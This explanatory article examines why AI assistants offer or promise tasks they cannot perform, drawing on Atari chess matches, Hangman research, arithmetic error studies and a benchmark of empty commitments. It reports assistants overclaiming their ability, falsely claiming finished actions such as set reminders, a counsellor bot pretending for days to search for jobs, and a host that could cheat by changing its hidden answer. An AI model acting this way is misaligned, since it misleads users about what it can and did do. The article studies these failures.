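# When AI assistants offer tasks they cannot do, and how to train offers that match ability

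## What does it mean for an assistant to offer a task it cannot do?

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Copilot or Gemini is a large language model, a program trained on text to continue text, inside a product that gives it instructions and sometimes tools such as a calculator or a calendar. Besides answering questions and carrying out requests, assistants offer things nobody asked for, such as a quiz, a spreadsheet, a reminder or a game. Some of these offers are for tasks that the assistant reliably fails at in the same product.

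Robert Caruso, an engineer at the software company Citrix, encountered a clear example of such an offer in June 2025 (Time Extension, 2025). He had been discussing Stockfish and AlphaZero, two programs that play chess far better than any human, with ChatGPT, which was running OpenAI's GPT-4o model. According to PC Gamer's *ChatGPT got 'absolutely wrecked' at chess by the 48-year-old Atari VCS*, ChatGPT then offered to play against Video Chess, a 1979 Atari 2600 cartridge that looks only one or two moves ahead. ChatGPT predicted an easy win and, because Caruso had described himself as a weak player, offered to teach him strategy along the way. It lost at beginner level. Over ninety minutes, it confused rooks with bishops, missed pawn forks and tried to move pieces that were no longer on the board. ChatGPT's first explanation was that the Atari's icons were too abstract, but switching to standard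 chess notation did not help. It gave some sound advice when it had the position right.

A month later, Caruso tried Microsoft Copilot, this time on his own initiative. PC Gamer's *After conquering ChatGPT, Atari 2600 Video Chess destroys Microsoft Copilot* reports that Copilot claimed to think 10 to 15 moves ahead. When Caruso explained that ChatGPT had lost track of the board, Copilot replied that it would remember the previous moves. Seven turns in, it had lost a bishop, a knight and two pawns and had captured only one pawn. Windows Central's *Copilot and ChatGPT went against a 4 KB Atari chess game* adds that when Caruso asked Copilot to draw the board, the drawing did not match the screenshot he had given it.

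Google's Gemini never played. It likened itself to a modern chess engine and cited articles about the two earlier matches as evidence that ordinary language models are bad at chess. Caruso replied that he had run those matches, and that both assistants' misplaced confidence had stood out. According to PC Gamer's *Google's Gemini AI backed out of a chess match*, Gemini then wrote that it would "struggle immensely" and recommended calling the match off. The reversal is hard to interpret because Gemini had already cited the earlier losses while making that comparison. The user's evident doubt was new, and a model that tends to agree with its user would have backed down whether or not it could play.

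All of this is one engineer's account of a few games with 2025 models. Several outlets retold it from his posts and an interview. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) provides some independent support for the first result. In it, GPT-4o played 30 games against an opponent that picks legal moves at random, and won one, drew 27 and lost two. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* reports a significant improvement in play from the Gemini 2.5 generation to Gemini 3. Chess against an Atari may therefore already be a poor example of a task that assistants cannot do, though it is still a good example of an assistant proposing a task beyond its ability at the time.

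### Offers, promises, answers and reports

Philosophers of language distinguish the content of an utterance from its force, which is what the speaker does by uttering it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example "You'll be more punctual in the future", which could be a prediction, a command or a threat. An assistant's sentences about chess also differ in force, and they go wrong in different ways.

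An answer is right or wrong when the assistant gives it. Copilot's drawing of the board was an answer, and Caruso could check it immediately against his screenshot. A report describes work as finished. ChatGPT's concession of defeat was a correct report. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard example of a false one, in which an assistant writes "Done! Reminder set for 9 am" when no reminder exists.

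A promise is a statement by the assistant that it will do something, usually in reply to a request. Copilot made one when it told Caruso that it would remember the previous moves. Tang and colleagues follow the philosopher John Searle in holding that a promise presupposes that the speaker can perform the act. An assistant that cannot act after the conversation ends fails to meet that condition when it promises a reminder for tomorrow. Tang and colleagues call such a promise an empty commitment.

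An offer here is an unrequested proposal by the assistant to do a specific task if the user agrees. ChatGPT's proposal of a match fits this definition, as does its side offer of lessons. The other two matches fit less well, because Caruso came to both assistants with the match in mind. Those assistants claimed, before doing any work, that they could do more than they could, which is overclaiming.

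The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Contract Law* quotes the American *Restatement*, on which an offer shows willingness in a way that justifies the other person in thinking that "his assent to that bargain is invited and will conclude it". A user who accepts a chatbot's offer to play chess doesn't enter a contract, but the offer works the same way, because the user's "yes" is supposed to be the only thing still missing.

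Evidence about promises does not necessarily apply to offers. Tang and colleagues built their benchmark from 293 requests for later action, and they count offers such as "want me to draft it?" separately because the assistant runs again when the user replies. Such an offer can pass every check on whether the assistant will be running, but the assistant may still do the task badly.

### Why a failed offer differs from a failed request

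Suppose a user asks an assistant for a game of chess and it plays terribly. The user chose the task, perhaps out of curiosity, and the assistant could only try or decline. An assistant that declines requests it could have served is less useful. If the assistant had proposed the game itself, it could have avoided the failure without refusing a request, by suggesting something else or nothing at all.

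An assistant's offer may also lead the user to assume it can do the task, even if the offer contains no boast, just as people generally assume that someone who volunteers to translate a letter knows the language. A user who would hesitate to ask a chatbot to keep track of a chessboard has less reason to hesitate when the chatbot suggests it. How often users reason this way is an empirical question, and Caruso's experience is a poor guide because Caruso, who went on to test one assistant after another, is not a typical user.

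### Ability belongs to a deployment

Whether an offer exceeds an assistant's ability depends on what "ability" means. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin propose that, roughly, a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". They count an output as an attempt if the best explanation of the output is that it was directed at the task, and they suggest a test that requires no view about whether models have intentions. The output should change when the input changes in a way that matters to the task, but not when only the wording changes. If a user writes "Whatever I ask, output 57" and then asks for 23 + 34, the reply "57" is correct. But the reply would presumably still be 57 if the user had asked for 24 + 34, so the model was not adding.

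The condition also prevents unfair judgments of a model. A refusal is not a failed attempt, so Gemini's withdrawal does not show how well it would have played.

Under Harding and Sharadin's general definition, a model can do a task if there is *some* set of background conditions in which it reliably succeeds. They identify the model with its parameters and architecture, and treat prompts, tools and the like as conditions that an evaluator may vary. By this definition, GPT-4o may well have been able to beat Video Chess. Hong, in *An Atari game from 1979 "wrecked" ChatGPT in chess*, quotes the IBM engineer Chris Hay, who would bet that ChatGPT could probably win if it were allowed to write code and given a notepad for tracking the game. But Caruso had accepted an offer from ChatGPT as it was set up at the time. For such cases, Harding and Sharadin describe a narrower, "deployment-specific"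 ability, which holds fixed whatever the developer has fixed and tests the model on the inputs it will receive in use.

Only that narrower sense matters for offers. A deployment is the model together with the tools, memory, running time and instructions it has in a given product. Ability is the rate at which a deployment succeeds at a task when it tries, judged by a stated test. Unlike the yes or no that Harding and Sharadin's definition gives, a rate distinguishes an offer that works nine times in ten from one that works half the time.

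Whether an assistant can do a task depends on what counts as success. In the experiment by Kolasani and colleagues, GPT-4o lost none of its 30 games through an illegal move or an invalid command, so its success rate is 100% if the test is to get through a game within the rules, and about 3% if the test is to win. The range of the task matters just as much. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave multiplication problems to several small models without tools. Gemma 4 E2B solved 40% of problems with two two-digit numbers, but only 0.8% of those with a three-digit and a four-digit number, so an offer to "multiply some numbers" could be fair or hopeless depending on the numbers. Ability also depends on whether the model has room to write out intermediate steps. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that without that room, most models solve over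 90% of three-digit multiplications, while five-digit ones were beyond the frontier models of the time.

Kolasani and colleagues also show how much a single tool can affect what a model can do. In their standard set-up, a model can call up the current board, ask for a list of legal moves, and make a move. They score results on a scale where 50 means as many wins as losses. Against the random opponent, xAI's Grok 3 Mini scored 61.7 with all three tools and 36.7 without the list of legal moves, though the model itself was unchanged. An offer to beat a random player would have been reasonable with the list but not without it.

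The same change raised OpenAI's o4-mini from 73.3 to 86.7. With 30 games per setting, chance could explain that rise fairly easily, and the drop for Grok 3 Mini less easily. Even so, an added tool may not add ability, so a developer has to measure the model and tool together.

### Where the habit of offering comes from

Assistants acquire their abilities and their manner of speaking over several rounds of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. Fine-tuning trains it further on a smaller, chosen set, typically example conversations that show how an assistant should reply. In preference training, people or other models compare replies to the same message, and the training makes the preferred kind of reply more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model produces attempts, a person or program scores them, and the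 training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The last two overlap in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the score comes from a second model that predicts which replies people would prefer.

A cheerful offer at the end of a reply can please a rater who will never accept it. Ash Minhas, another IBM employee whom Hong interviewed, blames the chatbots' overconfidence on reinforcement learning from human feedback. He thinks it trains models to sound helpful and confident because users would abandon a system that expressed uncertainty. This is an informed opinion, but Caruso's conversations are not evidence for or against it. Training on the task itself can improve a model's ability to do what it offers. *ChessArena* (2026) reports that fine-tuning made Qwen3-8B, a small open model, substantially better at chess.

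### Calibration and discrimination

An assistant could avoid bad offers if it had some sign beforehand of which tasks it would fail. Researchers look for that sign in advance confidence, the probability of success a model states before attempting a task. These estimates can be good in two separate ways.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed success rates. If a model gives each task in a large group a 70% chance of success and succeeds at about 70% of them, it is well calibrated on that group. Discrimination is how well the model's confidence separates the tasks that succeed from those that fail. A common measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation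 gives 1.

An assistant that will complete seven of ten tasks and fail three might estimate, before starting, a 70% chance of success on each. Its calibration is perfect because its average confidence equals its success rate. But its AUROC is 0.5, because all 21 possible pairs of one success and one failure are ties. Its estimates match its overall success rate but can't show which three tasks it will fail.

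A product can use that confidence to decide which tasks the assistant offers. If the threshold is 60%, the assistant offers all ten tasks and fails at three. If the threshold is 80%, it offers none, which leaves seven missed offers, meaning useful tasks it could have done but didn't offer. No threshold does better, because the model is equally confident about all ten tasks.

A second model assigns 95% confidence to each of the seven tasks it will complete and 80% to each of the three it will fail. It is overconfident, because its average confidence is about 90% and its success rate is 70%. But it ranks every success above every failure, so its AUROC is 1. If the assistant offers only tasks with at least 90% confidence, it will offer exactly the seven it can do. It would still mislead a user who asked about one of the other three, because it would say the task had an 80% chance of working.

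## Which games and long calculations do assistants offer and then fail at?

An assistant can rule out some tasks without estimating its chances of success, because the product it runs in lacks something the task requires. Hosting a game of Hangman is the clearest case, since in many products the assistant has nowhere to store the secret word. In chess and long arithmetic, however, the assistant can see everything it needs and fails by making mistakes, which newer models make less often.

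In nearly all the experiments on these tasks, a researcher asks the model for a game or calculation and measures how well it does. The results therefore describe ability, not how often assistants offer these tasks unprompted. They are still relevant to offers, because a deployment that can't host Hangman on request also can't host it after offering to.

### Hangman without a secret word

In Hangman, the host thinks of a word and draws one blank for each letter. The other player guesses letters. The host fills in every blank where a guessed letter occurs, or takes away a life if the letter isn't in the word. A human host remembers the word.

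A language model keeps no running memory of a conversation, so each time the user writes, the product sends it the conversation so far, and it replies from that text. Many current models write private reasoning before they reply, and they could pick a word there, but products often delete the reasoning once the reply is finished. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a developer guide from the period of GPT-5.5, describes a conversation in which messages and replies carry over between steps but reasoning does not. On such a model's second turn as hangman host, the text it receives includes its claim to have a word and the six blanks it drew, but no word.

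Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, tried the game on three commercial assistants in November 2025: ChatGPT with GPT-5.1, Gemini with Gemini 3, and Claude with Sonnet 4.5. All three said they had a word, drew the blanks and answered "Is there an 'A'?" Gemini shows users a summary of its private reasoning, which gave the word as GALAXY on the first turn and JUNGLE on the second, when Gemini told the user that there was no A.

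The researchers then asked each assistant whether the word was written anywhere it could see, and told it to say so if not. All three admitted that it wasn't, though the question had strongly hinted at that answer. Their next suggestions were offers nobody had asked for. Gemini had just explained that it forgets whatever it does not write down, yet it offered to carry on with a word that it would now "mentally" lock in. It also offered to restart and print a hash of the word, a code computed from the word that would let the user check later that the word hadn't changed. Gemini would have forgotten the word either way, and couldn't have recovered it from the hash without a tool that could hash a whole dictionary and look for the match. Claude's suggestions included a different game that suited its abilities better, an offer it could have kept.

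### The impossibility theorem

Baldelli and colleagues place Hangman in a class they call Private State Interactive Tasks. At the start of such a task, the assistant picks a secret *s* from a set *D*. In every later round, a fixed rule *R* determines the correct reply from the secret, the conversation so far and the user's latest input. In Hangman, *D* is a dictionary and *R* is the rule for filling in blanks.

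A public-only chat agent is one whose replies depend only on the visible conversation. Its reply in round *t* is y_t ~ π(· | H_{t−1}, x_t), where H_{t−1} is the conversation through the previous round, x_t is the user's new input, and π is a probability distribution over replies. The agent's replies can be random, but their probabilities can't depend on anything hidden.

A proper game must meet two conditions. "Hidden-state consistency" means that every reply is correct for one fixed secret. "Public underdetermination" means that the conversation still fits at least one other secret until the rules of the game determine the answer. The theorem states that no public-only agent can guarantee both conditions.

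Suppose the board shows _A_E, CAKE and GAME both fit the game so far, and the user guesses K. The agent must reply with _AKE if the secret is CAKE, or say there is no K if the secret is GAME. But it sees the same conversation in both cases, so its probability of giving each reply is also the same. Always filling in the K is wrong when the secret is GAME, always denying it is wrong when the secret is CAKE, and tossing a coin is wrong half the time for either word. The agent could do better only if something in the conversation distinguished the two cases, which would reveal the secret to the user. The general proof is the same for any two secrets that still fit and any input for which they require different replies.

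### Does a fixed rule escape the theorem?

The proof relies on the phrase "if the secret is GAME", but it isn't obvious what would make this condition true for an agent with no memory.

An assistant playing Hangman could work out its secret word again on every turn by converting the letters of the user's opening message into a number with a set formula, then looking up the word at that position in a fixed dictionary. The opening message stays in the conversation, so the assistant would get the same word each time, say CAKE, and answer every guess correctly for it. The board _A_E would still fit GAME under the rules. This assistant uses only the public conversation, and it meets both conditions as Baldelli and colleagues define them.

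Taken literally, the theorem is therefore too strong. The proof assumes that the same conversation could have gone with either secret word, but a fixed procedure allows only one. The argument does show that a public-only agent can't stay faithful to a secret it chose privately, meaning that the choice left no trace in the conversation. The task requires this kind of choice, and it's what people normally mean by "I've thought of a word". One can also keep the theorem's original wording by requiring that the conversation fit another secret even for someone who knows the agent's procedure. The imaginary assistant then fails the second condition, because anyone with the formula could work out CAKE from the opening message.

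Real models follow a weak version of such a procedure because they tend to pick the same words. When asked to reveal their secret, GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, most often gave "planet", and the smaller GPT-OSS 20B most often gave "python". A model that arrived at "planet" every time it read the conversation would keep the same secret without any memory. But the word can easily change between readings, as in the switch from GALAXY to JUNGLE.

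An assistant can safely offer a trivia quiz in a product where it should not offer to host Hangman, because it can work out the answer again from its own question. For example, if it asks for the capital of Australia, it can work out Canberra again on the next turn.

A host can also play without a secret and never get caught. *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (Kocakir and Ugurdag, 2026) studies Bulls and Cows, in which the host picks a five-digit number with no repeated digits and scores each guess by how many digits are in the right place and how many are in the number but in the wrong place. There are 27,216 possible numbers. On each turn, a host with no number could list all those that fit its earlier answers, pick one at random, and score the new guess against it. It would never contradict itself. In simulation, games against this host took 5.92 guesses on average, the same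 as games against an honest host. A host with no number could also cheat by always giving the answer that leaves the most numbers in play, which raised the average to 8.37 guesses.

So users see contradictions because models do not keep track of the game's history reliably. The theorem alone does not predict these contradictions. Kocakir and Ugurdag simulated a host that takes the history into account on 95% of turns and otherwise scores the guess as if the game had just begun. It contradicted itself in 12% of games. About a quarter of six-turn games would include at least one turn where the host ignores the history, but its answer on that turn can still fit the history by luck. When the host took the history into account on 80% of turns, it contradicted itself in 41% of games.

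On 26 November 2026 the researchers played five games against ChatGPT Voice, OpenAI's spoken assistant. In every game it said it had picked a number and later contradicted itself, for the first time between the fourth and seventh turns. In one game its first six answers ruled out every number except 73685, but when the researchers' program guessed 73685, ChatGPT answered that two digits were correct. When asked for its number at the end, it gave a number in four games, each time one that conflicted with most of its answers. In the fifth game it said it had forgotten. Five games, all in Turkish and on one account, are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they show that a leading product still had the problem in late 2026.

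### Copying the conversation to test for a secret

A smooth game doesn't prove that the host had a secret, so Baldelli and colleagues tested for one more directly. A scripted player starts a game and makes four guesses, and the researchers then make several copies of the conversation. In one copy, the player asks for the secret word. In each of five others, the player asks whether the secret is a particular word that fits the board, and one of these five words is the one the model revealed in the first copy. The model passes if it says yes to the revealed word and no to the other four. An assistant with a fixed procedure would rightly pass, because it has a definite word. One that improvises would usually fail, even if it never contradicted itself during the game.

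They ran 50 games per condition with four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The table gives the percentage of games passed for Hangman and for a task in which the model plays a patient with a hidden illness.

| Task and set-up | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hangman, plain model | 2 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| Hangman, four existing memory systems | 0–6 | 6–14 | 2–6 | 2–8 |
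| Hangman, all private reasoning kept | 94 | 82 | 94 | 98 |
| Hangman, private note rewritten every turn | 76 | 98 | 92 | 100 |
| Patient, plain model | 2 | 26 | 12 | 14 |
| Patient, four existing memory systems | 0–4 | 2–50 | 8–20 | 6–28 |
| Patient, all private reasoning kept | 66 | 54 | 16 | 82 |
| Patient, private note rewritten every turn | 70 | 96 | 18 | 56 |

The existing memory systems don't help with Hangman because they store and retrieve what the conversation contains, and the secret word never appears there. The private note works because after each reply the model updates a short text that the user can't see, and the product shows the model that text on the next turn. Keeping all the private reasoning also works, but takes about ten times as much space.

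In another version, the model decided when to update the note, and Qwen3 32B passed only 12% of Hangman games, compared with 92% when the update was automatic. An assistant with a notepad tool may therefore still be a poor Hangman host if it doesn't update its notes.

The timing of the copies made little difference. When the researchers made them after two, four, six or eight turns, plain GPT-OSS 120B passed between 8% and 18% of games.

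### The simulated patient

In the patient task, the user is a trainee doctor who asks yes-or-no questions about symptoms to work out the illness. A Hangman player can spot an error by comparing the final word with the board, but a trainee often has no such check. If the model denies a cough based on one disease and later reports swelling based on another, the trainee would notice only by knowing which symptoms go together, which is what the exercise is supposed to teach. The trainee could learn a combination of symptoms that belongs to no disease.

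It is unclear how often trainees would be misled. A 26% pass rate does not mean that 74% of them would be, because a model without a fixed illness can still give answers that happen to fit one. The pass rate may also overstate some models' ability. When asked to reveal the illness, GPT-OSS 120B showed a strong preference for sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease. If it defaults to sarcoidosis in every conversation of this kind, it can pass without having settled on an illness at the start, which might explain why it did better as a patient than as a Hangman host.

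Qwen3 32B barely improved with a private note. It tended to name the illness in the conversation, and a private note doesn't prevent that.

### Where a product could keep the secret

Kocakir and Ugurdag consider the places where an assistant might store a number. The model's weights, which are numbers set during training, are the same for every user and don't change during a conversation. Servers cache intermediate results to save computing time, but the cache depends only on the text the model has processed, so a choice the model never wrote down isn't stored there. Long-term memory features hold facts about the user, who can usually read them. Private reasoning could hold the number if the product keeps that reasoning and the model writes the number in it.

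Some products can now keep the secret word between turns. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a guide that covers Claude Fable 5.2, the model can use its reasoning from earlier turns if the application sends it back. The same model could therefore host Hangman properly in one application and not in another. The word could also be lost halfway through a game. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 can't read the reasoning of Claude Fable 5.1, so if an application switches from Fable to Opus between turns, Anthropic's service drops the earlier reasoning without an error message and Opus answers without it.

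Kocakir and Ugurdag propose a more robust arrangement in which a server picks the number instead of the model, a program scores the guesses, and the user receives a hash at the start to check the number against at the end. If the product has neither tools nor hidden storage, they recommend that the assistant say it can't keep a secret and offer to be the guesser instead. The guesser needs only the answers in the conversation, so the assistant doesn't need hidden memory, but it still has to reason well from those answers.

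### Chess and other games with a visible board

Every move in chess is public, so a model can in principle work out the position from the conversation, and the theorem doesn't apply. Assistants lost to the Atari in 2025 because they made mistakes, and models now make far fewer.

*LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, a public leaderboard from chessbenchllm, has language models play chess against each other and against chess programs of known strength. On every turn, the model receives the current board, the moves so far and its own earlier reasoning. If it makes an illegal move, it gets one more try, and a second illegal move loses the game. A program that moves at random has a rating of 400.

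| Model and reasoning setting | Released | Rating | Moves legal at first attempt | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | November 2024 | −53 | 83.5% | 211 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal | December 2025 | 328 | 92.4% | 20 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, medium | December 2025 | 1866 | 97.9% | 27 |
| GPT-5.5, high | April 2026 | 378 | 97.2% | 38 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | September 2026 | 1996 | 99.5% | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, high | November 2026 | 1867 | 98.2% | 11 |
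| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | November 2026 | 2243 | 99.8% | 13 |

GPT-4o rates below the random program, probably because it forfeits so many games by making illegal moves. The best recent models rate above Maia-1900, a program built to imitate human players rated about 1900, which scores 1816 on this leaderboard. The ratings are rough, with a 95% interval of 2038 to 2449 for Gemini 4 Carbon, and the leaderboard's maintainer expects the models to do worse against people, who are better at finding and exploiting a weakness.

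Newer models have mostly stopped making illegal moves and losing to very weak opponents, at least when they see the board every turn and have time to reason. Release date alone is a poor guide to how well a model plays. GPT-5.5 came out after Gemini 3 Flash but rates about 1,500 points below that model's medium reasoning setting. The amount of reasoning matters at least as much. On its minimal reasoning setting, Gemini 3 Flash plays worse than the program that picks moves at random, so a product that uses this setting for quick replies shouldn't offer a serious game of chess.

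Models still often make illegal chess moves in unfamiliar positions when they do little reasoning. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) asked models for a single move in each of 1,500 positions. A third of the positions were common in master games, a third came from ten random moves by each side, and a third had pieces placed randomly on the board. With both models on their lowest reasoning settings, Gemini 3 Flash made illegal moves in 0.2% of the common positions, 8.2% of those reached by random moves and 51.6% of those with randomly placed pieces, while Claude Opus 4.6's rates were 2.2%, 17.0% and 72.0%. The rules are the same in every position, so a model that had fully learned them should do about equally well in all three groups. However, some of Claude's errors were only in notation. Across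 the whole test, 14.4% of its answers were not valid chess notation, and the researchers counted those as illegal.

Moving GPT-5 from minimal to moderate reasoning effort cut the average value it lost per move by 72%. In the scattered positions, it still lost roughly the value of a knight or bishop with each move. Those positions may be harder, as Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge, and they don't occur in normal games. But amateur games leave the well-known openings within a few moves, so the middle group is the more relevant warning for an assistant that offers to play.

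Both sets of measurements give the model the current board. In an ordinary chat, the user may type only "knight takes e5", and the assistant has to keep track of the position itself. A leaderboard rating of 2000 does not show how well it would do that.

### How errors accumulate in a long calculation

Each step of a long calculation is easy on its own. If a model gets each step right with independent probability *p* and never corrects a mistake, it completes *t* steps without error with probability p^t. At 99% accuracy per step, it completes 200 steps without error about 13% of the time, and at 99.9%, about 82%. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers on paper takes about 200 steps, made up of 100 single-digit products and roughly as many additions.

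*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to find how long a task can be before the success rate falls to a chosen level *s*. The answer is about ln(s)/ln(p) steps, where *p* is the accuracy on each step. For a 50% success rate, that gives 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. An improvement that would hardly show in a test of single steps can therefore make a hopeless offer to do a long calculation reasonable. A user who has seen a model do ten steps correctly also has very little evidence that it will get the next 200 right.

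Real errors aren't independent, so the actual completion rate can be higher or lower than the formula gives. Suppose a model gets every step right on half of all problems and 98% of steps right on the other half. Its average step accuracy is 99%, but it completes about 51% of 200-step problems, rather than the 13% expected if errors were independent. This model should offer to solve only the easy half. A model that corrects its own mistakes will also complete more problems than the formula gives.

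One error can also make later errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. On each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step. But when the models had to answer without reasoning first, even the best one in this comparison, Qwen3 32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

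To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers. With a fully correct history, very large models were still almost perfect at turn 100. The more wrong answers they inserted, the less accurate the next answer became, and making the model larger did not fix this. They suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will continue a history full of mistakes with another mistake. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

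With reasoning, models could also do much longer calculations in a single reply. The researchers measured how many words each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, even models as large as DeepSeek-V3 managed at most six. With it, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the steps were independent, GPT-5 would have made about one error in 10,000 steps and Claude about one in 2,000. These models date from 2025, and current ones may well manage more.

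Researchers disagree about what such failures show. Shojaee and colleagues argued in 2025 that reasoning models give only an "illusion of thinking", since they break down when a puzzle gets longer. Sinha and colleagues reply that those models followed the correct plan for many steps before making a mistake, so the fault was in carrying out the plan. Their own experiment supports this, because the models had the plan and still failed. But the experiment used a narrow task, a sum, which can in theory be done in parallel. In many real tasks, each step depends on the last, and an early mistake can change which steps come next. A user who accepted the offer gets a wrong answer whether the fault is in reasoning or execution, but a tool can often prevent execution errors.

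### Multiplication and code tools

Multiplication is also hard because a model writes a number from left to right, while the carries run from right to left. For example, 3,333 × 3 is 9,999 and 3,334 × 3 is 10,002, so changing the last digit of the input changes the first digit of the answer. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) reports that standard training to predict the next piece of text did not teach these long-range connections between digits to a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models. A transformer did learn the connections when its training began with written-out steps and gradually removed them.

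*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) objects that multiplication does not inherently require long-range connections. In the method taught at school, each step involves only two nearby digits and a carry. On this view, the difficulty comes from how the network lays the problem out. Both papers study how networks learn to multiply and do not test assistants in use, but together they help explain why it matters so much whether an assistant has room to write out its steps. An assistant that must give the product at once has to handle all the distant connections together. Writing out the school method reduces the work to short steps, but there are a great many of them and their errors accumulate.

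A code tool removes most of this problem. The model writes one line of code and the computer multiplies the numbers exactly, however long they are. The assistant can still copy a digit wrongly, set up the wrong calculation or misreport the result, but it has a handful of chances to go wrong instead of hundreds. An offer to work out a 30-year loan repayment schedule month by month, for example, may be sound only when the tool is switched on.

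Tools help less when the steps call for judgement. Sinha and colleagues point out that such reasoning is often hard to turn into a program, and that a model can also fail to call the right tools reliably. An assistant that offers to sort 300 customer comments by tone can use code to count them, but it still has to read each one and judge its tone correctly.

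## Why do assistants promise reminders, messages and other actions they cannot carry out?

Reminding someone to pay the rent tomorrow takes far less skill than chess or long multiplication, but it requires a program that will be running tomorrow and a way to reach the user. Many assistants have neither, yet some still promise the reminder.

A developer described a similar case on OpenAI's forum, in an undated post called *Prompting Assistants leads to more non-truths around capabilities*. The developer had set up a career counsellor whose instructions included listing suitable jobs. Asked for next steps, the counsellor offered to begin a search. The developer accepted, and the counsellor promised to get in touch when it had a list. Three days later it was still explaining how it would deliver the results. It admitted that it couldn't search job postings only after the developer openly doubted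 that it was looking for jobs.

This is one person's story, but it shows how an offer becomes a promise as soon as the user says yes. Most of the research covers only promises made when a user asks for something, such as a reminder or a callback.

### What developers tell a model, and what they leave out

A model learns about the product it runs in mainly from the text it receives. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, explains that a message from OpenAI or the developer lists the available tools, what each does and the syntax for calling it. A model can work out from a calendar tool's description that it can add an appointment. But the list may not include whether the model will run again before the user next writes, or whether it will remember the conversation next week. According to Tang and colleagues, developers almost never tell a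 model whether it will run again.

An assistant can't work out from general knowledge which actions it can carry out, because products differ. OpenAI lets developers start a reply in the background and check on it later, so an application built that way could truthfully tell its user to expect a result in ten minutes. With OpenAI's *Async tool calling*, a model can keep working while a slow tool runs, but the developer's application still has to run the tool and return the result.

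Some instructions do supply the missing facts. An unofficial web page, *GPT-5.2 Thinking*, reproduces what appears to be a leaked set of instructions for that model. They describe it as "incapable of performing work asynchronously or in the background" and forbid it to tell users to wait. The *Model Spec* has a more general rule that a model should be explicit when it can't fulfil an instruction. This rule covers requests from users or developers, so it would not stop an assistant from offering a job search unprompted.

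### When a promise is empty

Tang and colleagues write a commitment as c = ⟨x, y, φ, α, ρ, δ⟩. Once condition φ holds, the debtor *x* owes the creditor *y* the action α within the time window δ, unless ρ releases the debtor. In "I'll remind you at nine tomorrow", the assistant is *x*, the user is *y*, the reminder is α, and φ is the clock reaching nine. The window δ is how late the reminder can arrive and still be useful, and ρ might be the user cancelling it.

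Φ_A denotes everything the deployment allows the assistant to do. It covers the assistant's tools and whether it can act after its reply ends, schedule later actions, remember things between conversations, and create obligations for other people. A promise is feasible if at least one course of action within Φ_A would carry out the promised action α when the condition φ holds and within the time limit δ. Otherwise, it is an empty commitment.

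"I'll email you the summary" is a capability failure if the assistant has no email tool. "I'll remind you tomorrow" is a temporal failure if the assistant won't be running tomorrow and nothing can restart it. "A colleague will call you back" is an agentive failure if the assistant cannot get a colleague to act. A promise can fail in several ways at once, as "I'll email you tomorrow" does when the assistant has neither an email tool nor a scheduler.

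An assistant can also fail to act when it has the right tool. If it says "I'll remind you at nine" but never calls its scheduler, no reminder will arrive. Tang and colleagues call this an unanchored promise. If it says "I've saved that" when it has saved nothing, they call the statement a false action claim.

Feasibility is a weak requirement. A promise is feasible if at least one course of action could fulfill it, so a promised reminder is feasible even if the deployment's reminders fail half the time. But anyone who has the reply and knows what the deployment can do can check feasibility immediately, without waiting to see whether the reminder arrives.

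The same check would identify many bad offers, because if the user says yes to "Shall I remind you tomorrow?", the assistant has to make a promise that its deployment may or may not be able to keep. But the failure rates that Tang and colleagues report don't include offers.

### How often small models promise what they can't do

In 93 of the benchmark's 293 requests, the user wants a reminder or follow-up. In the others, the user wants the assistant to watch for an event, arrange a callback from a person, deliver something later, or remember a fact for next time, with 50 requests of each kind.

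Tang and colleagues tested each request in five setups. The first has no tools. The second has a clock, a calculator and a document search, none of which lets the model act later. The other three add a scheduler, a memory, or a way to pass cases to a human team. The model gets a description of its role and tools and, in one of two information conditions, a short paragraph on what it can and can't do between messages. Its role is either a general assistant or a support agent for a utility company. Four open models of 8 to 14 billion parameters (Gemma 4 12B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Ministral 3 14B) gave a total of 23,440 replies.

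As general assistants with no tools and no information about their situation, the models failed in 45.9% of replies. They made an empty commitment in 37.2% of replies and falsely claimed to have completed the task in 8.7%. In another 41.2%, they declined honestly or told the user how to get the result some other way. Qwen had the lowest failure rate, at 35.5%, and Ministral the highest, at 59.7%. Another model labelled the replies and marked somewhat too many as failures, but after a correction based on human labels, the overall failure rate is still at least 31.5%.

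The next table gives the failure rate, in per cent, for models that saw only their role and tools.

| What the assistant has | General assistant | Support agent |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | 45.9 | 30.6 |
| Clock, calculator, document search | 32.8 | 18.3 |
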